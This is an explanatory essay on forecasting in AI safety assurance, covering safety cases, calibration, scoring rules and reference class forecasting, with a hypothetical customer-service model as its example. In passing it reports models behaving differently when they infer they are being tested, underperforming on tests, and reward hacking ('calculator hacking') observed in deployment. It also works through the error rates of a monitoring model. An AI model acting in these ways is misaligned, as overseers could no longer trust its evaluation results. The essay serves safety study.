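# Base rates, calibrated forecasts and track records in AI safety assurance

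## Assurance decisions and the forecasts they rest on

AI safety assurance means using evidence that others can check to give people justified confidence that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes this work as measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the resulting risks, and communicating the findings to those who rely on them. Some of those people must decide whether to put a system into use, on what terms, and whether to keep using it. Poor assurance can lead them to use a system while it is still unsafe, or to wait so long that its benefits are wasted. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, describes both errors.

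Whoever makes an assurance decision has to judge how likely the system is to fail, and how badly. They can draw on three sources. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of comparable cases. An expert forecast is the probability that a knowledgeable person or group gives to an outcome. It is most useful when the forecaster is calibrated, which means, for example, that events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A track record is the history of someone's predictions or of a system's use.

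### A model before and after release

In a hypothetical example, an electricity supplier wants a customer-service model to answer its million customers' questions about their bills. The model can look up accounts and grant refunds of up to £50. Staff have tested it on 5,000 conversations they wrote themselves, and the launch is a month away.

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text or predictions, and most models today learn how to do so from data. An AI system combines one or more models with the parts that make them usable, here a chat window and a connection to the accounts database. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, draws this distinction and defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a model or system, before or after release. The supplier's 5,000 trial conversations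 are an evaluation. Deployment means putting the system into real use, and it starts when the first customer types a question.

Results from pre-release tests often fail to carry over to deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI. Test suites cover too few of the uses that could set off bad behaviour. Testers choose prompts because they are difficult or likely to cause failure, so the mix does not resemble ordinary use. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more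 reliable models. A supplier that tuned a customer service model to be friendly could therefore miss the increase in errors if it relied on standard tests.

### The forecast inside the decision

Approving the launch commits the supplier to a forecast about future conversations. Suppose the service would save £2 million in its first year, and a large leak of account data would cost £40 million. If nothing else is at stake, launching pays only when the chance of such a leak that year is below 5%, because 5% of £40 million is £2 million. A manager who approves the launch is acting as if the chance is below 5%, even without writing down an estimate.

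The milder and harsher options also rest on forecasts. Taking away the model's power to grant refunds makes sense if the manager expects this to prevent more loss than the slower service will cause. Withdrawing the model after a bad month makes sense mainly because a bad month is evidence that more will follow.

Some of these forecasts have to be stated. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international product-safety guidance in defining risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, also builds on probability and severity. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the models that pose the largest risks. Signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of each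 such risk, and to going ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, then reduce the risk and assess it again. They also report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. But they may give the estimate as a percentage range or as a word such as "moderate", which nobody can later check against events as they could a percentage.

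Developers increasingly set out the reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other safety-critical industries adopted it later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the supplier, an objective might be that the model falsely promises a refund in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The argument is the reasoning from the 5,000 trials to that conclusion, the trial logs are the evidence, and the scope is billing questions in English from account holders. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

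Safety cases contain forecasts throughout. The sample case that Buhl and colleagues sketch defines its objective as a probability, with the risk unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The sketch also leaves a margin for the capability gains expected over a year from better prompting and supporting software. Setting that margin requires predicting what users and engineers will discover. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists seven families of evidence that a safety case can use, including test results, expert opinion and data from the field.

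Reviewers challenge a case by looking for what Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the British defence laboratory, call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a log in which the supplier's model promises refunds it was not authorised to offer. An undercutting defeater removes the reason for believing the claim without showing that it is false. Here, that would be the discovery that staff wrote polite, well-spelled test questions and that customers' questions are not like that.

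Feakins and colleagues also criticize, more broadly, how AI developers use the method. They argue that an aerospace engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with tests as one step among many, whereas AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model in which testers found nothing wrong. That seems right, and it matters for forecasting. A case that starts with a finished model extrapolates from a sample of tests, so it can be no better than the sample, while a design history gives separate reasons to expect that failures will be rare. It is also uncertain whether safety cases of any kind prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues, who recommend them, concede that there is little empirical evidence, though most practitioners consider them effective.

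### Five things to forecast

Forecasters predict at least five kinds of outcome, because "Will it be safe?" is too vague a question to assign a probability to. These outcomes differ greatly in how soon the result is known and how much doubt remains about it.

| Outcome | Example | When the answer arrives | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Will the supplier's model answer 95% of 1,000 billing questions correctly? | Within hours | Exact |
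| Crossing of a capability threshold | Will a developer's next model be able to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon? | After weeks or months of testing | Often open to dispute |
| Rate of a misbehaviour in use | In how many of every 100,000 conversations will the model falsely promise a refund? | Weeks after release | Fairly clear, if someone samples and labels conversations |
| Incident | Will the model expose customers' account data within a year? | Months later, or never | Clear once someone finds it |
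| Catastrophe | Will an AI system cause an event with 1,000 or more deaths this year? | Perhaps not for decades | Clear only if it happens |

A test score is the easiest measure to predict and check, but the furthest from harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. These rates show how often a model passes or fails on prompts that the test's makers chose. To get closer to a measure of exposure, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. If the supplier's model refuses 95% of attempts to obtain someone else's address, and one conversation in 1,000 contains such an attempt, the result is 0.05 × 0.001, or five unrefused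 attempts per 100,000 conversations. This figure still leaves out severity, and Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm it does.

Capability thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. Signatories to the European Commission's code must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has yet reached. Such an estimate is hard to score because it may never be clear whether the event happened. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that further testing would show a new model to be over a threshold. Someone who had forecast a 30% chance of a crossing by that date would have had no agreed outcome to compare it with. Experimenters have also observed models underperforming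 on tests, which makes it even harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A forecast of a misbehaviour rate can be checked if someone counts the cases. OpenAI's staff call one form of misbehaviour "calculator hacking" and class it as reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how training rewards a model). Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of it per 100,000 in the use of GPT-5.4 and then observed 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 21, and this error is useful because people can see it. The count is limited because another AI model labelled the conversations and the sample left out business customers and users who had not agreed to share their data.

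Incidents are harder to count. A year without a reported leak could mean that nothing leaked or that nobody noticed. The information that would explain an incident is often scattered across several organisations, and some of it may be gone by the time the developer hears of the harm. The European Commission's code gives this as the reason for keeping records before anything goes wrong.

Even perfect reporting would hardly help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe, because very different risks would probably produce the same record. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% likely if the annual risk were one in 1,000, and 99.9999% likely if it were ten thousand times smaller, at one in ten million.

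### Two kinds of track record

These delays determine who can build a record and what the record can cover. A forecaster's record is the scored history of past predictions by a person, group or program. It can justify trusting the next prediction if the next question resembles the old ones. An operating record is the history of a system's use, including the amount of use and the failures observed. It can justify trusting the system as long as the system and the way people use it stay much the same.

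A supplier can easily have a good forecasting record and a model with a bad safety record, or the reverse. If its safety team predicts 400 false refund promises in the first month and the logs show 410, the team has forecast very well but the model is doing badly. If the logs show three, the model looks fine but the team's next forecast deserves less weight. The same logs can be used to assess both the model and the forecast, but they are a fair test of the forecast only if the team fixed it before looking at them. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions in advance for GPT-5.4.

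Both kinds of record appear in the European Commission's code under other names. Signatories must leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and its size should depend partly on the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is a forecaster's record. They must also monitor a model after release, which produces an operating record. In July 2026 the Commission's AI Office discussed with signatories how information from real-world use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

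Neither record provides much evidence for the rows near the bottom of the table. Forecasters can collect hundreds of scored predictions about test results in a year but none about catastrophes, and skill at predicting test results is weak evidence of skill at predicting catastrophes. An operating record has a similar gap because it mostly covers ordinary days.

### One launch, three sources

The broadest question for the electricity supplier's manager is how often launches like this go wrong, which a base rate can answer. Suppose the manager finds 40 companies that put a language model in front of customers, and six of them withdrew it within a year, a rate of 15%. Eight of the 40 let the model grant refunds, and three of those eight withdrew it, a rate of 38%. Choosing the narrower comparison group, or reference class, more than doubles the figure, though neither rate uses any information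 about the supplier's own model.

None of the 40 models could open account records, so no base rate covers the risk that an attacker uses the chat window to extract them in bulk. The manager therefore asks the security engineers how the present system differs and how much the difference matters. Their answer is a probability that expresses their degree of belief, based on what they know. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends that assessors give a range where they are unsure and describe how strong the knowledge behind it is. The engineers put the chance of a large leak in the first year at between 2% and 10%, and add that they have never attacked a language model themselves. Of 30 earlier security problems that they rated at about 5%, two occurred. That is a respectable record, but all 30 concerned ordinary software.

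The supplier can run a pilot to start a record of how the model behaves with real customers. In 20,000 pilot conversations, the model makes eight false promises of a refund. At that rate, a million conversations a month would produce about 400 false promises, which the supplier can budget for or try to reduce. No customer saw another's data in the pilot, but this is weak evidence that none would after launch. If the model exposed data once in every 100,000 conversations, a pilot of this size would still have about an 82% chance of showing no exposures, and the full launch would bring about ten a month. The pilot customers also weren't trying to break in. The manager therefore has little evidence about the risk of a large leak except the engineers' range, which extends both above and below the 5% at which the launch stops being profitable. The supplier could pay for a proper attack test first,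 or launch the model without access to the accounts.

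## Calibration and the scoring of probability forecasts

Of the 30 earlier problems that the electricity supplier's security engineers had rated about 5% likely, two occurred, which suggests good calibration. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review for the US Defense Department by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), defines a forecaster as calibrated if, in the long run, the share of statements given the same probability that prove true equals that probability. This must hold for every probability the forecaster uses.

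To check calibration, an assessor sorts past forecasts into bands, such as 60% to 69%, and plots the share that came true in each band against the band's average forecast. For a calibrated forecaster, this calibration curve is a straight diagonal line. The check only works on a set of forecasts. If engineers give a leak a 5% chance and it happens, that alone does not show that they were wrong.

Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy and confidence. In an experiment by Oskamp, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, undergraduates judged from 200 personality-test profiles whether men in a veterans' hospital were there for psychiatric or medical reasons. They chose correctly 70% of the time (their accuracy) and gave their own choices an average probability of 78% (their confidence). The eight-point gap is overconfidence, a form of miscalibration. None of these figures measures discrimination,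 which is how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster who gives every case the base rate can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all.

### Scores that make honesty pay

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Assessors average it over many questions. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is better for both scores. A forecast of 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The corresponding log scores are 0.22 and 1.61. The 2018 paper *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* points out that if the events are independent, a forecaster's log scores add up to −ln of the probability they assigned to the full set of outcomes.

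Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Someone who believes the chance is q but states p expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared gap is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore expects a Brier score of 0.09 if they report 10%, 0.10 if they report 0%, and 0.13 if they report 30%.

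Other natural-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.1 + 0.8p and would minimize it by forecasting 0%. Accuracy also fails, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so 1% and 49% count the same. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) recommends using accuracy only as a sanity check.

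A proper score gives forecasters a reason to report their true probabilities only if they want a good average score. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who had shaped their answers to raise their chance of coming first. Bold forecasts that are likely to be right or wrong together raise that chance, so a company that promotes whichever safety forecaster ranks first each year would encourage them.

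### A hundred questions

Suppose the supplier makes 100 changes to its customer-service model, and ten of them cause a serious fault. Before each change, three forecasters state the probability of such a fault. Ann says 10% every time. Ben says 80% for ten of the changes, eight of which cause a fault, and about 2% for the other 90, two of which cause a fault. Cara says 100% for the ten changes that Ben put at 80%, and 0% for the rest.

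The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is c(1 − c), where c is the overall share of events that happen. It depends on the questions, not the forecaster. To calculate miscalibration, the assessor groups identical forecasts, squares the gap between each group's forecast and the share of its events that happened, and averages the squares, weighting each group by its size. Resolution is the same weighted average, but of the squared gap between each group's share and c. It is large when the forecaster has sorted the questions into groups in which events happen at very different rates.

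| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.036 | 0.15 |
| Cara | 0.004 | 0.054 | 0.09 | 0.040 | Infinite |

Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help the supplier decide which changes to review. Suppose a full review of a change costs £20,000 and would prevent a fault costing £100,000. A review then saves money on average when the chance of a fault is above 20%. Relying on Ann, the supplier would review nothing and lose £1 million to ten faults. Relying on Ben, it would spend £200,000 on ten reviews, prevent eight faults, and lose £200,000 to the other two.

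*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that proper scores in general can be split in a similar way, and better-informed forecasters gain through the resolution part. Judging by calibration alone can favor the worse forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else looks miscalibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099. The apparent miscalibration also rests on only five forecasts about a single conclave, which is far too few to judge calibration.

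### Rare events

The Brier score barely penalizes Cara's certainty, while the log score gives it an infinite penalty. This difference matters for safety, where most forecasts concern events that probably won't happen. Three forecasts of an event with a true chance of 1% illustrate it. Multiplicative error here is the larger of the forecast and the true rate divided by the smaller.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Multiplicative error |
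|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.0100 | 0.092 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.0180 | 0.127 | 10 |

If an event's true probability is 1%, a forecast of 0.01% is too low by a factor of 100 but worsens the expected Brier score by only 1%. A forecast of 10% errs on the cautious side by a factor of ten and worsens the expected Brier score by about 80%. The 0.01% forecast worsens the expected log score by 65%, but the 10% forecast still does worse. Of the three measures, only multiplicative error ranks the 0.01% forecast as the worse one.

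For an event that happens one time in ten, a forecaster who always says 0% gets a better expected Brier score than one who always says 25%, even though the supposedly impossible event keeps happening. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, concluded from similar cases that meteorologists should abandon the score, and openly based the argument on intuition. The example doesn't show that the Brier score is improper, since the true probability of 10% gets a better expected score than either forecast. Jewson's objection is to how the score ranks two wrong forecasts, which is nearly always the comparison that has to be made in practice.

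A calculation also supports using the log score for systems that could cause a disaster. Suppose people take a precaution whenever the forecast exceeds some threshold, and lose money when a forecast leads them to act needlessly or to miss an event. If those two costs are scaled to add up to 1, the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally, is exactly half the Brier score. Thresholds below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. The log score comes from the same calculation with far more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, and the threshold for a system that could cause a disaster is near 0.

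Averaging scores across rare and common events makes comparisons of skill even less reliable. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin tosses and half are events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses scores 0.125. Another forecaster, who has no special knowledge of the rare events but predicts the coin tosses somewhat better than chance, appears more skilled, with a better score of about 0.10.

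The Australian weather-research centre CAWCR notes that deliberately overforecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, but that squared-error scores penalise this harshly. For safety work, it seems better to forecast the probability one actually believes and account for the consequences of a miss when setting the threshold for action. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether a forecast was too high out of caution or by mistake.

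For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues tested their main hypotheses with a form of the log score and described individual misses by multiplicative error. Since a ratio to zero has no finite value, they replaced each rate of K cases in N with (K + ½)/(N + 1), so that zero cases in 100,000 counts as about 0.5 in 100,000. Their 21-fold miss on calculator hacking would have scored only about 0.03% worse than a perfect forecast of the rate under the Brier score, compared with about 23% worse under the log score.

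Multiplicative error compares rates, so it can't score a single yes-or-no question. When counts are small, such as one case predicted and three observed, the error may be mostly due to chance. The log score is very sensitive to wrong labels. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when software looks up the answers to forecasting questions. If a grader wrongly records a harm in one case out of 100, a correct forecast of 0.01% will score as badly as if the true rate were 1%.

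### How many answers it takes

Checking a small probability takes many resolved questions. If a forecaster keeps saying "well under 1%" but the true rate is 1%, 100 questions will pass without an event 37% of the time. That chance falls below 5% only after about 300 questions, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.049 (the same arithmetic limits what a failure-free operating record can prove). Supporting a claim of 0.01% takes about 30,000 questions without an event. Refuting that claim can take far fewer if the true rate is much higher. At a true rate of 1%, there is a 95% chance of at least one event within 300 questions, compared with 3% at a rate of 0.01%. These figures assume that the questions are independent.

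Larger probabilities are hard to check too. If the true rate behind the engineers' 5% forecasts had been 15%, they would still have seen two or fewer events in 30 about 15% of the time. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns that in small samples, chance alone can also make a forecaster's score worse than the score from stating the observed base rate. For example, a forecaster who correctly gives 5% to each of 20 independent events has a 36% chance of seeing none of them, for a score of 0.0025. The same forecaster has a 19% chance of seeing two, for a score of 0.0925, which is worse than the 0.09 from stating the observed base rate of 10% each time.

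The three-part split is also biased. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* shows that it overstates miscalibration in finite samples. Missing real miscalibration is also common. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a forecaster who says 20% for events that happen 35% of the time and 80% for events that happen 70% of the time. On a 100-question test, this forecaster could have up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. Weighting experts by their calibration requires far more answers than most experts have ever given.

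### Weather forecasters

The best evidence that people can be calibrated comes from rain forecasters, who learn within hours whether they were right. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had marked by how sure he was. Those he thought almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, and those he marked doubtful came true 78.7% of the time.

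Early American forecasts were less well calibrated. In 1951 eight professionals in Salt Lake City made 1,095 forecasts and mostly overstated the chance of rain. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest this was hedging, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella for nothing than about getting wet. The national weather service began including rain probabilities in its public forecasts in 1965. Its records for April 1967 to March 1968 include more than 16,800 forecasts for each forecast period. Stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of three percentage points in the first period and five in the third.

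Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, ran three experiments in four weather offices, on temperature ranges, on rain, and on how guidance forecasts affect the forecasters' own. The results were mixed. Across 7,188 rain assessments in Great Falls and Seattle, forecasters overstated the chance of rain. Murphy thought the national records gave a truer picture, since they came from real work by people with more practice using probabilities. For the next day's high temperature, forecasters gave ranges that should have missed the actual temperature 25% of the time, and in two experiments they missed it 27% and 21% of the time. Their later paper, *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), concludes that forecasters can make reliable probability forecasts of both precipitation and temperature.

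Even in weather forecasting, the wording of the question made a large difference to calibration. Forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, made 6,110 rain forecasts over a year without a clear rule on whether a trace of rain counted. Their probabilities for six-hour periods were very well calibrated if traces counted, but too high if they didn't. Their probabilities for twelve-hour periods were very well calibrated if traces didn't count, but too low if they did. A forecast that a model will "cause a data leak" has the same problem unless someone first defines a leak.

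Knowing about weather is not enough for good calibration, either. In another study, 28 participants forecast temperatures up to five days ahead and total rainfall over five days. Lichtenstein and colleagues estimate that 30% of the outcomes fell outside the participants' ranges, which should have missed only 2%.

### Overconfidence in the laboratory

People without this practice do much worse. In a well-known experiment by Alpert and Raiffa, Harvard business students gave ranges for quantities they did not know. One group tried to set ranges that would miss the true value 2% of the time, but their ranges missed it 46% of the time. Another group aimed for 0.2% and missed 40% of the time. Across the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, ranges meant to contain 98% of true values typically missed 20% to 50% of them.

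Having the data did not prevent overconfidence. In a study by Brown, 31 people forecast 14 quantities, such as the consumer price index, with the historical figures in front of them. The true value fell outside their 98% ranges 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 quantities, using the lowest and highest past values as the range would have avoided every miss.

The pattern is similar for single questions. People who say 90% are typically right about 75% of the time on moderately difficult questions, according to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a later study from the same line of research. Overconfidence grows with difficulty. In 16 experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People adjusted their confidence too little for difficulty, so they were overconfident on hard tests and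 underconfident on easy ones.

Expertise didn't improve calibration in the one direct comparison. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge, got 76% right on each set, and were no better calibrated in their own field. Experts who know more will answer more questions correctly, but knowing how often they are wrong is a different skill.

Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that if experts set ranges too narrowly at several levels of a safety analysis, the errors compound instead of cancelling. The Rasmussen report, a 1974 study of American nuclear power, gave such ranges for failure rates at each level of its analysis, and the rates were supposed to fall within them 90% of the time. Lichtenstein and colleagues don't show that the report's ranges were too narrow, but the laboratory results made it reasonable to suspect so.

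### What feedback does

The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters as groups with little or no overconfidence. All three get regular feedback, but that doesn't prove feedback is the cause, since the questions they face also differ from laboratory questions. An experiment by Adams and Adams gives more direct evidence. Fourteen people judged 156 pairs of words in each of five sessions and saw their calibration curves after each one. Thirteen improved, and the average error fell by 48%, while it rose by 36% among six people who saw no calibration results.

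With this kind of feedback, people can see that, say, only 75% of their 90% statements come true, and give lower probabilities next time. They can do this without learning anything about the subject. Oskamp gave one group calibration training, and their average confidence fell from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%. Another group learned rules for reading the profiles, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% with no change in confidence. Both groups became better calibrated, but only the second made better judgements about patients. Trainers therefore need to report resolution too, or people may learn to give the base rate every time, as Ann does.

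The gains from feedback and training are limited. After getting feedback on ten questions and being urged to widen their ranges, two groups of Alpert and Raiffa's students reduced the share of true values falling outside those ranges from 39% to 23%, still far above the intended 2%. A film expert predicted attendance for 175 cinema programmes over more than a year and learned each result, but improved only in the first few days. Lichtenstein and colleagues had modest hopes for training in 1976, but concluded in their 1981 update that it helps "only to a limited extent".

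Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, go further and suggest that such training may be misplaced. They argue that forecasters who don't learn outcomes as they go should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose 20 possible leaks all depend on whether one hidden flaw exists, and an engineer believes each has a 10% chance of happening. Either none will happen or all 20 will, and the engineer will look badly calibrated either way. Questions about models that share software or training data could easily be dependent in this way.

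People learn even less from experience when they keep no written records. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people don't naturally group events by the probability they once gave them. People also misremember their forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth had students forecast the results of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia. The students later recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events that occurred, and lower ones to events that did not.

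Most safety experts are in a worse position than these students. A weather forecaster who makes one rain forecast a day can check 300 forecasts in under a year. A safety engineer who judges one 1% risk a month would need 25 years to collect as many, and by then the systems would have changed many times. Some harms come to light late or never, and people dispute whether others count. Good safety work also removes evidence, because if an engineer puts the risk from a flaw at 30% and the company fixes it, nobody learns whether 30% was right.

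Safety teams can still practise on questions that resolve quickly, such as next month's test scores or the number of false refund promises in a week. Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over to other tasks. In a second experiment by Adams and Adams, eight people received calibration feedback for four days on tasks such as estimating dots and lifting weights. On the fifth day, they were better calibrated on word pairs than eight others who had received no feedback. But people lower their confidence too little as questions get harder, so a team that is well calibrated on refund promises may still be overconfident about a large data leak.

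## Base rates and the choice of reference class

Safety experts get few chances to check their judgement of rare harms, so forecasts of these harms should start from how often they have happened in comparable cases. People tend to neglect this base rate even when they know it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining a base rate with new evidence, shows how large the resulting error can be.

### A monitor with mostly false alarms

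Suppose the electricity supplier adds a monitor, a second AI model that reads every conversation and raises an alarm when the customer-service model seems to have given dangerous advice about home wiring. Such advice occurs in one conversation in 10,000. The monitor catches 95% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. If D stands for dangerous advice and A for an alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is

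P(D given A) = P(A given D) × P(D) / P(A)

= (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094.

If 100 in a million conversations contain dangerous advice, a monitor that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real because dangerous advice is so rare. An alarm is still strong evidence, since it raises the chance of dangerous advice from one in 10,000 to about one in 106.

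Catching every case would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% instead would raise it to 49%. A developer can easily miss the problem if half the conversations in the test set contain dangerous advice, because 99% of the monitor's alarms on that set would be real.

The supplier can't treat the number of alarms as the number of cases either. A million conversations would produce 10,094 alarms, about 100 times the true number of cases. Subtracting the expected false alarms works only if the supplier knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If that rate were 0.99% instead of 1%, the same number of alarms would imply about 206 cases rather than 100. It is safer for staff to read a random sample of the alarms, plus a sample of unflagged conversations to look for misses.

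Someone who assumes that each alarm is 95% likely to be real is neglecting the base rate. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated this error in a 1973 experiment. They told one group that a set of personality sketches described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another group the reverse. By Bayes' theorem, the first group's odds that the person in any given sketch was an engineer should have been more than five times the second group's, but the two groups gave nearly the same answers. When a sketch contained nothing relevant to the person's job, both groups put the chance near 50%. When people were given no sketch, they used the base rates correctly.

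### The outside view

People neglect base rates in planning too. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

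The first estimates came from what Kahneman and Tversky call the inside view, which builds a forecast from the details of the case and a plan for how it will go. The outside view leaves out most of those details and bases the forecast on how similar cases turned out. The expert had known about the other teams but hadn't thought to use them in the first estimate.

One anecdote proves little, but Flyvbjerg also describes an experiment on new college students. On average, the students expected to do better than 84% of their peers. Another group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their average rating was 20% lower but still overconfident.

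### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure with three steps:

1. Find a class of past projects that is large enough to give meaningful statistics and similar enough to the new one. The road class had 172 projects.
2. Work out how often overruns of each size occurred. Of the road projects, 40% overran by at most 10%, and 80% by at most 32%.
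3. Place the new project in that distribution. A road with an estimated cost of £100 million needs a budget of £132 million for an 80% chance of staying within it, or £115 million for a 50% chance.

Planners may use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors did. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, warn that adjustments without objective evidence can reintroduce optimism bias.

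Flyvbjerg found that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads, and that forecasts had not improved in 70 years. If poor data were the cause, some forecasts would be too high and others too low, and the errors would shrink as the data improved. Flyvbjerg therefore blames optimism and deliberate understatement by people competing for funds. Reference class forecasting can correct honest optimism, but people who gain from a low estimate have no reason to use it. For them, Flyvbjerg recommends independent review and penalties for misleading forecasts. An AI developer eager to launch has a similar reason to prefer a low estimate of risk.

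In 2003 Britain's Treasury told planners to correct for optimism, and from 2004 local authorities seeking transport funds had to use uplifts like Flyvbjerg's. The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)* still requires an explicit correction, based where possible on the errors in an organisation's own past forecasts. Planners may reduce this correction as they pay to prevent specific risks. For transport schemes, the government's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires an outside view and names reference class forecasting as one way to do this.

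The first recorded use was in 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter expected a total cost of about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for risk and optimism. Consultants applied the new uplifts and estimated that the budget would need to be £400 million to have an 80% chance of being enough. In 2005 the team behind the wider tram project still claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within its funding, although Flyvbjerg and Budzier judge that data available at the time implied a 20% risk of exceeding it. The tram overran by 52% in real terms, which was not exceptional, since 6% of the 63 light-rail projects in their reference class overran by 143% or more.

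The uplifts changed as the reference classes grew. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose data include Flyvbjerg's, recalculated them for the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020).

| Project type | Projects, 2004 | Uplift for 50% / 80% certainty | Projects, 2020 | Uplift for 50% / 80% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 40% / 57% | 355 | 19% / 60% |
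| Roads | 172 | 15% / 32% | 977 | 16% / 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% / 55% | 117 | 20% / 62% |

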